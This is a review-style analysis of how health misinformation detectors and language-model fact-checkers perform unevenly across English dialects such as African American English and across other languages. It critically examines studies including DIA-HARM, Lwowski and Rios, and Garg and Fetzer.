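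Some health labels are also closer to judgments of tone. Sepulvado and Burke-Garcia describe a NORC project that labels posts about COVID-19 vaccines by rhetorical strategy, such as stressing uncertainty about safety or appealing to the authority of a public figure. They warn that a list of strategies may leave out ways of communicating that certain groups use. Törnberg's result on education also raises the possibility that a model rates health claims as less credible when it infers that the writer is uneducated, though Törnberg did not test this.

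### When an article inherits its outlet's reputation

Checking articles one by one is slow, so many datasets label every article as reliable or unreliable according to its outlet, much as CoAID does for its true news. *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works for news about American politics. Two journalism researchers, one of them a former professional fact-checker, judged articles individually, counting those that were partly or mostly false as fake. Their verdicts matched the outlets' labels only 51% of the time.

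The mismatches between outlet labels and individual articles went both ways. Of 368 articles from outlets labelled as fake, 250 were mostly true. At one such outlet, Bipartisan Report, only 12 of the 76 sampled articles were fake by the researchers' standard. NewsBusters had a good rating, but 32 of its 79 sampled articles were fake by that standard.

The study compares the political left and right and does not examine ethnic groups. In health, the same practice would probably disadvantage small publishers. A neighbourhood clinic's website might explain sickle cell disease well, but it is unlikely to appear on a list of trusted outlets alongside the WHO and WebMD, so its articles would not be used as examples of accurate writing. The same problem can arise when a system weighs evidence. Neumann and colleagues describe one that relies on crowdsourced credibility ratings for about 4,300 outlets,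 and point out that raters from a majority group may underrate a reliable source they don't know.

### Style as a shortcut to truth

A classifier will use any wording that helps it match the labels, even if that wording has nothing to do with whether a claim is true. This can create bias even when every label is correct.

Suppose that 5% of health posts are misinformation in both SAE and AAE, but that developers found most of their AAE posts by searching for known hoaxes. In the training data, 30% of the AAE posts are therefore misinformation, compared with 5% of the SAE posts. Now the classifier scores two new posts that make the same claim, one in each dialect. The claim itself is of a kind three times as common in misinformation as in accurate posts. A classifier that had learned the training data perfectly would combine the two clues like this:

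odds of misinformation = odds for that dialect in the training data × 3

For the SAE post, the odds are 5/95 × 3 = 0.16, or a probability of 14%. For the AAE post, they are 30/70 × 3 = 1.29, or 56%. With a threshold of 50%, the detector flags only the AAE post, although the correct probability for both is 14%.

Park and colleagues' work offers some evidence that misinformation detectors rely on style. Their detector used features such as the number of question marks, emotional words and mentions of political identities, none of which measures truth. When they trained it on labels for individual articles, it was right 74.5% of the time. By the paper's totals, 516 of the 706 articles were mostly true, so calling every article true would have been right 73% of the time. An earlier study with the same features reached 87.9% using labels for whole outlets. The features apparently predicted an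 outlet's reputation much better than an article's accuracy, though the earlier study probably also had far more articles to learn from.

Detectors can also use a single word as a shortcut. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses a test of four hate speech detectors on harmless sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur about themselves or their friends. The detectors got only about 18% to 40% of these sentences right, but they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

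Something similar could happen with "Tuskegee", the place in Alabama where US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. If most of the training posts that mention it are anti-vaccine, a detector might flag an accurate account of the study. It could also miss a dangerous claim that contains none of the familiar warning words. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, argue that relying on surface wording causes both kinds of error, often in the same community. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and one had its worst rates of both errors in the same language. Their tests covered hate speech and similar harms, not health claims.

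### Whose claims get checked

Even a detector with no dialect bias can fail a small community if check-worthiness depends on what interests the general public. Fact-checkers have used a similar standard. Until 2023, Snopes said it wrote about whatever the most readers were asking about.

How developers word their questions to annotators can greatly affect the labels. Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, cite a study of COVID-19 tweets in which check-worthiness varied substantially with the wording. For the dataset in *Diverse, but Divisive* (Neumann, Lee and colleagues, 2024), American crowdworkers rated 160 claims separately on their interest to the general public and their likelihood of harming some demographic groups more than others.

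Language models that answer the second question may favour some people's views. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 this question without mentioning gender, its ratings were closer to men's than to women's, particularly on divisive topics. The evidence is limited, since only 27 workers took part, men supplied two-thirds of the ratings, and only ten of the claims were about health and science. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date.

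Neumann and Wolczynski used a simulation to estimate who benefits when a model chooses which claims to check. They divided the users of a real Twitter follower network into a majority with about 75% of the accounts, a minority and a small group of experts. One topic mattered more to the majority and another to the minority. Simulated users posted and shared true and false claims, a model sent some of them to fact-checkers, and any claim found to be false disappeared from the network. The researchers then measured how much this improved each user's beliefs, giving more weight to the topics that mattered to that user.

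Under every approach, the majority gained 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as the minority. Training the model on equal numbers of popular claims from each community helped both groups but raised this ratio from 1.33 to 1.86. One likely reason is that the system multiplied each claim's predicted check-worthiness by its predicted reach, and a claim confined to a small community reaches few people. Neumann and Wolczynski say their results can be used to rank the approaches but not to predict the size of the effect on a real platform.

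### Where the evidence runs out

Systems that search an archive of past fact-checks depend on someone having already checked the claim. Neumann and colleagues counted fact-checking organisations by continent, using data from the Duke Reporters' Lab's worldwide census.

| Continent | Organisations | Per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 81 | 135.9 |
| Europe | 99 | 132.5 |
| Australia | 5 | 119.1 |
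| South America | 39 | 89.9 |
| Africa | 34 | 24.8 |
| Asia | 87 | 18.6 |

North America had about seven times as many fact-checking organisations per person as Asia. This is a crude measure of coverage because it counts a two-person project and a large newsroom equally. It also doesn't show gaps within continents. For example, an immigrant community in Chicago gains little from American fact-checkers who don't read its language.

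The total has grown since then but is now falling. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten opened and more than thirty closed. PolitiFact (2026) reports that the projects work in 116 countries and in 70 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. These totals don't show whether the gap between continents has narrowed. The International Fact-Checking Network (2026) surveyed 141 of the remaining organisations and found that coverage had fallen in every topic category.

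A web search can fill some of the gaps, but commercial search engines may rank small sites low even when those sites hold the most relevant information. A system that reads only the first page of results will miss them. Neumann and colleagues add that Western organisations checking claims about other parts of the world may lack local context.

Claims about traditional remedies are especially hard to check. Suppose someone correctly posts that a tea made from a local plant is dangerous to take with blood thinners. If the plant has no clinical trials or fact-checks and only a few mentions in a regional language, the system's search returns nothing useful. The system may then treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the claim is false, or match the post to a fact-check about a different herb. It could just as easily miss a false claim that the tea cures high blood pressure. Sepulvado and Burke-Garcia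 make the general point that an incomplete or outdated database of facts will bias the results. They don't measure this bias, so the size of its effect on claims about remedies remains a guess.

### How the losses compound

The system can flag a false post only if the post gets through every stage, so the share that gets through all of them is the product of the shares that get through each one. In the example below, the first row uses Blodgett and colleagues' figures for langid.py and assumes that they apply to misinformation. The second and third rows use invented figures, and the fourth uses the miss rates of 20% and 30% from the earlier example.

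| Stage | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| The language filter keeps the post | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| The system selects the claim for checking | 90% | 80% |
| The search finds the right evidence | 90% | 80% |
| The detector flags the claim | 80% | 70% |
| Share of all misinformation flagged | 60% | 39% |

No single stage has a gap of more than 10 percentage points, but the whole system misses 61% of the false AAE posts and 40% of the false SAE posts. An audit of only the last stage would show less than half of that 21-point gap. It might show even less if the posts with the most AAE features drop out at earlier stages, because the remaining AAE posts would be the ones most like SAE.

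If the language filter discards an accurate AAE post, the detector can't wrongly flag it. The early stages therefore protect some accurate posts, but they also hide false ones from the detector. Poor evidence, by contrast, can add false positives, as in the vaccine-and-masks example.

Datasets such as MM-COVID take their labels from published fact-checks, so a rumour that nobody chose to check provides no training example. A new detector trained on that data is then more likely to miss the rumour when it spreads again.

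## What have tests on dialects of English found?

Some researchers test a detector by collecting real posts and inferring the dialect of each one. Tests of this kind have used tweets about influenza, but the task was to find posts about flu, whether true or false. Other researchers rewrite the same text in several dialects and compare the labels the detector gives each version. These tests have covered misinformation, including some about health, but several of their results conflict.

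### Finding tweets about flu

Health agencies sometimes track an illness by counting the social media posts that mention it. In *The risk of racial bias while tracking influenza-related content on social media*, Lwowski and Rios tested classifiers for this task on tweets in Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE). In their study, a false positive is an irrelevant tweet that the classifier counted, and a false negative is a relevant tweet that it missed.

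They trained three kinds of model on each of two datasets. The simplest, a linear support vector machine, adds up a weight for each feature of a tweet. A convolutional neural network picks out short runs of words, and a bidirectional long short-term memory network reads the tweet in both directions. Every model's error rates differed between the dialects, by 1 to 35 percentage points for the false positive rate and 1 to 23 for the false negative rate. The neural networks generally had larger gaps than the support vector machine, but the least fair model could differ between the datasets.

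The range may be this wide partly because only 2% to 5% of the tweets in each class were in AAE. If a test set held 1,000 irrelevant tweets and 2% were in AAE, a single mistake on those 20 tweets would change the FPR for AAE by five percentage points.

Lwowski and Rios also evaluated the models on a balanced dataset, which they made by undersampling, or discarding examples from the larger group. If the scarcity of AAE tweets alone caused the gap, equal numbers should close it. But AAE makes up only 3% of the tweets, so a balanced dataset keeps only 6% of the original. With so little data, a gap could also shrink because the model has become worse at SAE.

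The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA, 2020), where Rios worked, concluded that simple models are the fairest. It warned that governments relying on a biased system might limit vaccines and other resources for some populations. All three designs are older than the language models that developers now fine-tune or prompt, so the conclusion about simple models may no longer hold.

### Rewriting misinformation into 50 dialects

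*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested misinformation detectors using nine existing datasets. Two of them, CoAID and MM-COVID, are about health. The others cover politics, social media rumours and mixed topics, and one includes text written by AI. A preprint from April 2026 gives the detailed figures, and the abstract of the version published in July repeats the main ones.

Researchers used a tool called Multi-VALUE to rewrite about 4,200 texts into each of 50 varieties of English, from Appalachian to Singaporean. Each of its 189 rules changes one point of grammar. For example, some varieties use the "-ing" form with verbs such as "need", so one rule turns "We need to do this" into "We are needing to do this". In African American English, "will join forces" can become "finna join forces". The tool applies each rule more or less often depending on how common the feature is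 in the target dialect, according to an atlas of English varieties.

The rewritten text keeps the label of the original, because the claim is supposed to be the same. *DIA-HARM* is therefore a large version of the paired test described earlier. An automatic filter then removed texts that had barely changed or had drifted too far from the original, leaving 194,960 of 208,056.

The study covers 16 detectors. Ten are trained classifiers, of which three are older neural networks and seven are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The other six are prompted language models.

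### Small losses and two collapses

Lucas and colleagues trained the ten classifiers on SAE texts written by people, then tested them on the rewritten versions. F1 fell for nine of them, by 1.4 to 3.6 points out of 100. The tenth, CT-BERT, improved by 11.4 points. Lucas and colleagues suggest that CT-BERT did badly on SAE because it had learned from COVID-19 tweets and the test contained news articles. But the rewritten texts came from the same articles, so a fault in the SAE run seems at least as likely.

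F1 can fall only slightly even when one kind of error rises a lot. The table gives the FPR and then the FNR, in per cent, for five of the detectors on SAE and on two modern varieties of AAE.

| Detector | SAE | Urban AAE | Rural AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 1.9 / 1.7 | 2.4 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 5.0 |
| BERT | 2.0 / 1.8 | 4.5 / 4.3 | 3.8 / 5.0 |
| RoBERTa | 2.7 / 1.7 | 2.7 / 5.4 | 2.2 / 7.0 |
| BiGRU | 2.0 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 6.0 | 1.9 / 19.3 |
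| dEFEND | 1.8 / 3.1 | 1.1 / 10.5 | 1.0 / 26.7 |

On urban African American English (AAE), mDeBERTa's F1 fell only from 98.2 to 97.1, but the model missed more than twice as much misinformation. On rural AAE, the two older networks, BiGRU and dEFEND, missed about a fifth and a quarter of the misinformation, respectively. False positives changed much less, except with BERT. In the toxic-language studies of 2019, by contrast, classifiers mostly harmed AAE speakers by flagging harmless tweets.

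The largest drops occurred among detectors trained and tested on a mix of human and AI text. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 87.3 on SAE to an average of 67.3 on the dialects, and XLM-R's fell from 63.3 to 30.2. XLM-R already performed poorly on SAE, so dialect explains only part of its low dialect score. The other eight detectors changed by less than three points.

These mixed-text scores may be unreliable. Seventeen dialects, including urban AAE, Scottish, Jamaican and Maltese English, have the same F1 score to one decimal place on each of the ten detectors. Separate measurements would almost never agree that closely. Lucas and colleagues also estimated the FPR and FNR for mixed text from F1 instead of counting the errors, and marked the estimates for recalculation.

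F1 rose slightly when text written entirely by AI was rewritten. Lucas and colleagues think detectors recognise traces of machine writing that survive the changes in grammar. If so, the detectors are detecting who wrote the text more than whether it is true, and an accurate post drafted with a chatbot could be flagged as misinformation in any dialect.

### Which error dominates?

Averaged over the ten detectors, the FNR for human-written text rose by 1.4 points on the dialects and the FPR by 0.6. In 33 of the 50 dialects the FNR rose more than the FPR, and Lucas and colleagues call these dialects under-protected. CT-BERT lowers the average rise in FNR, because its own FNR fell by about 20 points. For the other nine detectors, the FNR rose by about 3.8 points on average.

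In the paper's error analysis, however, false positives outnumber false negatives by 6.5 to 1 (27,020 to 4,169) among texts that a detector judged correctly in Standard American English but wrongly after rewriting. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the main harm is the flagging of accurate posts.

Part of the difference is that the first result compares rates and the second counts errors. If accurate texts greatly outnumbered false ones, a small rise in the FPR would produce a large number of false positives. However, the test set seems to have contained more false texts than accurate ones. For example, the detector TextCNN had an FPR of 7.0%, an FNR of 15.4% and an F1 of 89.6 on the variety of Fiji English furthest from the standard. Out of every 100 false texts, it therefore caught 84.6 and missed 15.4. F1 for the misinformation class, the only version of F1 that fits the paper's error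 rates, is:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

Solving this gives 4.2 wrongly flagged texts for every 100 false ones. If those were 7.0% of the accurate texts, there were about 60 accurate texts for every 100 false ones. With that mix, the average changes in the two rates would add about four missed false texts for every accurate text wrongly flagged.

The error analysis also leaves out mistakes that rewriting happened to correct, but this can't explain the conflict either. The analysis counts 6,094 false positives for dEFEND, whose false positive rate was at most 1.9% in any dialect. Even if all 194,960 rewritten texts had been accurate, that rate would produce only about 3,700 false positives.

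The two results probably come from different training runs. In the error analysis, DeBERTa and XLM-R labelled every text the same way, yet both have an F1 of about 95 in the main results for human-written text. The rates are better evidence for which error grew more, because they don't depend on the mix of texts and have matching F1 scores. But the AAE figures in the table above rest on those rates, and in the error analysis rural AAE has the second-most false positives of any dialect. Until someone reruns the test, it would be unwise to tell AAE speakers that misses are their main problem.

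In the error analysis, tweets made up a third of the test texts but 72% of the false positives, possibly because a few dialect features make up more of a short text. The detector's confidence was above 95% in 81% of the false positives, so raising the threshold a little would not have prevented those.

### Retraining on dialect text

Lucas and colleagues then retrained the detectors on two different training sets. One contained only texts rewritten in a dialect chosen for each, and the other also included SAE texts. The choice of training set affected the results for urban AAE, which are again given with the FPR first.

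| Detector | SAE only | Rewritten text only | SAE and rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 2.4 / 4.5 | 6.3 / 2.8 | 6.2 / 2.7 |
| BERT | 4.5 / 4.3 | 5.3 / 3.4 | 12.1 / 2.0 |
| RoBERTa | 2.7 / 5.4 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 1.6 / 5.4 |
| dEFEND | 1.1 / 10.5 | 5.5 / 19.3 | 48.0 / 3.8 |

When trained only on rewritten text, the three transformers in the table missed less misinformation but wrongly flagged more accurate texts. Across all ten detectors and 50 dialects, the FPR averaged 4.7 points above its SAE level, and wrongful flags became a larger problem than missed misinformation in 43 dialects. When the training set also included SAE, the FPR rose by 11.3 points and wrongful flags were the larger problem in all 50. Much of that rise came from dEFEND, which flagged nearly half of the accurate texts. RoBERTa instead went back to missing more misinformation.

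These changes would matter more on a real platform than the F1 scores suggest. If 5% of 10,000 urban AAE posts were misinformation, as in the earlier example, replacing the SAE-trained mDeBERTa with the one trained on rewritten text would catch eight or nine more pieces of misinformation but wrongly flag about 370 more accurate posts. Dialect text may not be the only cause of these changes, since the new training sets also mixed AI-written texts with human ones.

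Lucas and colleagues emphasise RoBERTa's recovery after retraining, from an F1 of 87.3 to 97.1, but 87.3 is its score on SAE. The recovery is even larger when measured from its dialect average of 67.3, though that average comes from the doubtful mixed-text results. Retraining changed F1 by less than a point for several other transformers and made all three older networks worse. BiGRU fell from 96.1 to 91.2 when trained on rewritten text only.

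In another experiment, researchers trained detectors on one dialect and tested them on each of the others, for a total of 2,450 pairs. mDeBERTa had an average F1 of 97.2, dEFEND 88.1 and XLM-R only 39.8. Ghanaian and Manx English were the best dialects to train on, while Scottish and Welsh English were the worst. If the high scores held for real posts, developers could cover many dialects with data from a few. But Multi-VALUE applies many of the same rules in several dialects, so training a detector on one rewritten dialect exposes it to some of the artificial changes in the others.

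Lucas and colleagues recommend multilingual models such as mDeBERTa, but their results only weakly support this. On human-written dialect text, mDeBERTa scored 96.7 and BERT, which was trained mainly on English, scored 96.6. XLM-R, the weakest of the trained detectors, is also multilingual, although the abstract of the July version still lists it among the monolingual models.

### Results on health claims

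The paper doesn't give separate F1 scores or error rates for the two health datasets, so it can't show whether detectors handle health claims in dialect better or worse than political ones. MM-COVID texts made up 2,440 of the 4,169 false negatives in the error analysis (59%), but this could be because many of the false texts came from that dataset.

Some of the individual errors involved health claims. TextCNN caught the false claim that a flu shot raises the risk of coronavirus by 36%, but missed it in a version meant to be Maltese English. It also missed a claim that alcoholic drinks may help prevent infection after the text was rewritten in Falkland Islands English. BiGRU accepted an accurate text from CoAID but flagged it when it was rewritten in an earlier form of AAE. In that text, experts said that people's trust and the safety and supply of a COVID-19 vaccine needed attention before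 vaccination began.

### Prompted language models

The six prompted models had to label each text as real or fake news in a single word. Lucas and colleagues recorded any other answer as an abstention.

| Model | F1 on SAE | Average F1 on dialects | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89.3 | 78.3 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 67.2 | 5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 75.7 | 48.4 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 64% |
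| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 33.7 | 22.1 | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.1 | 0.2 | 98% |

All six models did worse on dialects, and five of them lost 11 points or more, though their starting scores differed widely. Lucas and colleagues interpret the abstentions as a sign that dialect text confuses the models. But the three models that abstained most also scored very low on Standard American English, so they had trouble with the task or the answer format in any dialect.

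A dialect's distance from Standard American English (SAE) does not explain the scores well. Mistral-7B scored 86.7 on rural African American English (AAE), close to its SAE result, but only 52.5 on colloquial American English, which is much closer to SAE. Llama-3.1-8B's scores dropped more clearly on AAE, to 65.4 for the urban variety and 59.0 for the rural one.

The error rates for these models are harder to use. In the table of error rates, Mistral-7B misses 99.3% of the misinformation in dialect, but in another table it catches 77.5%. Only the second figure is compatible with an F1 of 78.3. The false positive rate (FPR) on SAE is zero for every prompted model because Lucas and colleagues measured false positives against the model's own verdict on the SAE text. A rise in this rate therefore means that the model's verdict changed, whether or not the new verdict was wrong.

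Lucas and colleagues also tried four prompts on three small models and five dialects. Telling the model that it was an expert fact-checker gave the worst results for the two models that could do the task. Adding two worked examples in SAE raised the average F1 of Llama-3.2-3B on dialects from 18.1 to 62.3. Rewriting the same examples in the dialect being tested raised it to only 23.8. They conclude that the model fails to understand dialect even in its instructions.

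That conclusion needs a larger test. The F1 scores for individual dialects include 0, 28.6, 33.3, 57.1 and 66.7, which correspond to simple fractions typical of tests with very few texts. They are all consistent with about five false and five accurate texts per dialect. In a test that small, one different verdict could change F1 by ten points or more.

The models in the main comparison have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Companies can run these models cheaply, so the results are relevant to platforms with small budgets. The results are weak evidence about the much larger models now in wide use, which far more reliably follow a simple instruction to answer in one word.

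Tests on other tasks suggest that making language models larger may not remove the problem. Gupta (2025) found in *EnDive* that models consistently did worse on dialect than on SAE. The test excluded translations that were almost identical to the original, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary dialect text, which often differs from SAE by only a word or two. In Törnberg's paired texts, described earlier, dialect affected the toxicity labels given by models up to GPT-5. Neither study asked models to judge whether a claim was true.

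### How close is the rewritten text to real dialect?

Lucas and colleagues checked Multi-VALUE's changes by having a language model list those in each text and compare them with the features recorded for the target dialect. On average, only 20% of the changes in human-written texts matched, and 10% in AI-written ones. The figure was 21% for urban AAE and under 3% for white South African English. About a third of the human-written texts that passed the filter contained no confirmed feature of their dialect. These results are much less favourable than those of earlier work they cite, in which native speakers found more than 95% of Multi-VALUE's changes acceptable.

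The language model may have missed valid features, so the true figures could be higher. But some of the published examples are plainly faulty. The CoAID text about vaccines became "expert them says issue them such vaccine safety", and later included "a-resolved" and "a-administered". Speakers of AAE and Appalachian English normally put the prefix "a-" on verbs ending in "-ing", as in "a-raising".

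Other changes alter the claim itself. In one text, "I voted with Trump on trade" became "She voted Trump trade". BiGRU flagged the result as misinformation, which the paper counts as a false positive caused by dialect. A human fact-checker who saw only the second version would not know who "she" was or what she had voted for, and might well refuse to call it accurate.

Lucas and colleagues reply that their results are a lower bound. The rules can change only grammar, while real posts also differ in vocabulary, spelling and ways of making a point, so detectors that fail on grammar alone should do even worse on real posts. This argument has some merit, since none of the rules would turn "diabetes" into "sugar", and the language identifiers that Blodgett and colleagues tested had trouble with spellings such as "talmbout".

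The argument that the measured loss is a lower bound works only if the rewritten texts contain the differences found in real dialect without added errors. Dropped words and misplaced prefixes are errors that people who write in a dialect don't make. Language models have also been trained on plenty of real AAE from the web, but their training data probably doesn't include "issue them such vaccine safety". Detectors could therefore be more accurate on real dialect than on the rewritten texts. The measured loss might be too small or too large, so the test can't show that it is a lower bound.

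The pattern across dialects fits either explanation. Detectors' scores generally fell most on the texts that the rules had changed most. dEFEND scored 81.2 on the Fiji variety, whose rewritten texts were the least similar in meaning to the originals by an automatic measure. It scored 98.8 on Chicano English, whose texts had hardly changed. To help separate the effects, researchers could add a control group by making the same number of changes to each text without using features of any dialect, for example by deleting random short words. If F1 fell just as far, the detectors would be reacting to broken sentences.

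The high scores on SAE may not fully reflect an ability to detect misinformation. The best detectors reached an F1 of 98, compared with about 89 for the prompted models that judged Reddit posts about cancer. Texts from nine datasets differ in style and format as well as truth, and a detector can use those differences to guess the label. Lucas and colleagues think the detectors rely on style when they judge human-written text. If so, rewriting the texts in another dialect would disrupt a shortcut that might not have worked on new posts in any dialect.

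A better test needs misinformation that people wrote in their own dialect, but Lucas and colleagues know of no dataset that contains it. They propose collecting some with the communities concerned, starting with three to five dialects such as AAE, Singapore English and Nigerian English. For toxic language, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2025) combined automatic rewriting with translations that people helped to produce, in 60 varieties from ten language groups. Even a few hundred health claims translated by fluent speakers would show whether the losses in *DIA-HARM* come from dialect or from the rewriting.

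## How do detectors perform on health claims outside English?

Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 evaluations of language models on health tasks from 2022 to 2024 and found that 95% were in English. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) covers 21 languages, but its multilingual test measures only how often models reject true claims. Most tests that include false claims in languages other than English concern subjects other than health. The counts from Facebook concern health misinformation, but they date from 2020 and 2021.

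### True claims in 21 languages

In the UK and the EU, a food company may advertise a health benefit only if regulators have authorised the claim, for example that calcium is needed for normal bones. Garg and Fetzer took 1,975 authorised claims from the official registers and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate them into Hindi and the most common languages on the web. Seven language models then judged each claim three times in each language, answering 1 if the evidence supported it and 0 if not. The majority answer counted as the verdict.

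| Language | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 97.3% to 98.2% | about 2% |
| English | 96.2% to 97.3% | about 3% |
| Korean | 91.2% to 92.9% | about 8% |
| Persian | 87.8% to 89.8% | about 11% |

Because every claim was true, the last column is a false positive rate. A model that answered 1 (true) every time would have scored 100%, so the test can't show whether the models would catch a false claim in Persian. This may also be why the models scored higher in Portuguese than in English. A model slightly more likely to label claims true in Portuguese would score higher on this test but miss more misinformation elsewhere.

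At these rates, a detector would wrongly flag many posts on a platform where most posts are accurate. If 5% of 10,000 posts were misinformation, as in the earlier examples, it would flag 1,045 accurate posts at the Persian rate, compared with 285 at the English rate. Even if the detector caught every false post in both languages, only 32% of its Persian flags would be correct, compared with 64% of its English flags.

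Models were less accurate in languages whose grammar and word order differed more from those of English. The decline was modest for most models but steeper for Mistral and Phi-4, two open models small enough to run on a single computer. Accuracy was also near its lowest in Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish, the first three of which are among the world's most widely spoken languages. Grammar may not be the cause, because the languages closest to English are mostly European ones with plenty of text online, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of training data.

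Some of the rejected claims may have been badly translated. Garg and Fetzer checked by translating the claims back into English and measuring how close they were in meaning to the originals. The average similarity was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, and no language fell below 0.87. But the translator could leave medical terms in English if there was no local equivalent, and those terms come back unchanged even if they read oddly in a Persian sentence. No human reviewers rated the translations, so bad ones could still explain part of the gap.

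### Harder claims in English

The same seven models did much worse on 9,088 English claims from PUBHEALTH, getting 28% to 44% of them wrong. About 63% of the true-or-false claims in that dataset are true, so labelling every claim true would have produced fewer errors than the weakest model made.

Garg and Fetzer report that the models did best on COVID-19 claims and on text from Fox News and the CDC, and worst on general health claims and on abstracts from Nature's website. They conclude that topic and source matter at least as much as language. Their statistical model supports the COVID-19 result, with the odds of a correct verdict about 1.6 times as high as for claims about abortion. But it doesn't support the Nature result, because after adjustment for topic, reading level and the AI model used, Nature's claims were more likely than the CDC's to be judged correctly, though the margin of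 error was very wide.

The comparison between topic and language also relies on two datasets. The translated claims are all true and carefully worded, while PUBHEALTH contains true and false claims from news and social media. Garg and Fetzer did not translate PUBHEALTH, so the language gap on these harder claims could be smaller or much larger than eight points.

### Do larger and newer models close the gap?

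All seven models are now out of date, and Garg and Fetzer left out the strongest ones available at the time because of their cost. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested even older models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, about 17% of them on health. Accuracy differed between languages, and GPT-4o, the most accurate model, declined to classify 43% of the claims. Declining to classify a claim avoids wrongly flagging an accurate post but also leaves misinformation unflagged.

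Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, ran a test that nearly mirrors Garg and Fetzer's. It used 190 claims on general subjects in each of four languages, none of them true. Two small models received each claim with the text of a fact-check, minus the sentences that revealed the verdict.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
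| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |
| Greek claims translated into English | 64% | 51% |
| Romanian claims translated into English | 51% | 43% |

Translating the same Romanian claims into English raised Llama's score from 18% to 51%, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the language. The Romanian claims may also have been harder, since the claims differed from one language to another. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking with language models, notes that models often judge claims more accurately after translation into English.

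Shah's percentages are not exact detection rates. The paper reports scoring only the claims fact-checkers had refuted, but Llama's German score is 71% of all 190 German claims, and only 57% of those were refuted. A model could also lose points by answering that there was not enough evidence, which is a safer mistake than calling a false claim true. The study appeared in November 2026, but both models date from 2024, so it doesn't show that the gap persists in newer models.

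Model size seems to make a large difference. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 1,500 general claims, half of them true, in eight languages. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

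| Model | English | Average of seven other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.130 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.040 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.022 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.027 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.014 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.014 |

In Arabic, Llama-3B scored 0.523, which is close to chance. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.871 at separating true Arabic claims from false ones, so the model had encoded much of the relevant information but did not use it in its answers. The DeepSeek figure is doubtful because the paper's results for individual languages include an Arabic score of only 0.642, which would widen DeepSeek's gap to about 0.045.

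The seven other languages, which include German, Chinese and Russian, all have a lot of text online, and the claims were translated rather than written by native speakers. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested 12 languages on medical tasks and still found marked gaps for those with less text. Larger models have therefore probably narrowed the gap in major languages, but progress in other languages is less certain. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on false health claims. The results for small models still matter to platforms that need a cheap detector.

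### Mental health videos in Bangla

Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, tested small models directly on health misinformation. They took an English dataset of mental health videos from YouTube and BitChute and discarded those with short transcripts, which left 286. They translated the transcripts into Bangla with Microsoft's Azure service, and two native speakers, one a health expert, corrected the translations. An expert then identified the health claims and marked which were misinformation. The models received one prompt to extract the claims and another to label them.

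| Model | F1, English | F1, Bangla | Recall, English | Recall, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 42.4 | 63.8 | 31.3% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 55.7 | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0 | 23.4 | 23.1% | 15.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.9 | 17.0 | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.7 | 14.9 | 11.7% | 9.2% |

Farid and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that Bangla suffers from the same problems as other low-resource languages. Three models did worse in Bangla, Qwen3-8B did about the same, and Phi-4 did far better, so the average F1 was slightly higher in Bangla (35.0) than in English (34.2). But Phi-4 was one of the two models with the steepest decline across languages in Garg and Fetzer's test, so a developer can't safely choose a model for one language based on results in others.

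The paper describes its scores in some places as success at extracting health claims and in others as success at detecting misinformation, so it is unclear which they measure. If they measure extraction, Phi-4 missed 47% of the health claims in Bangla, true and false alike. Either way, recall was low in both languages.

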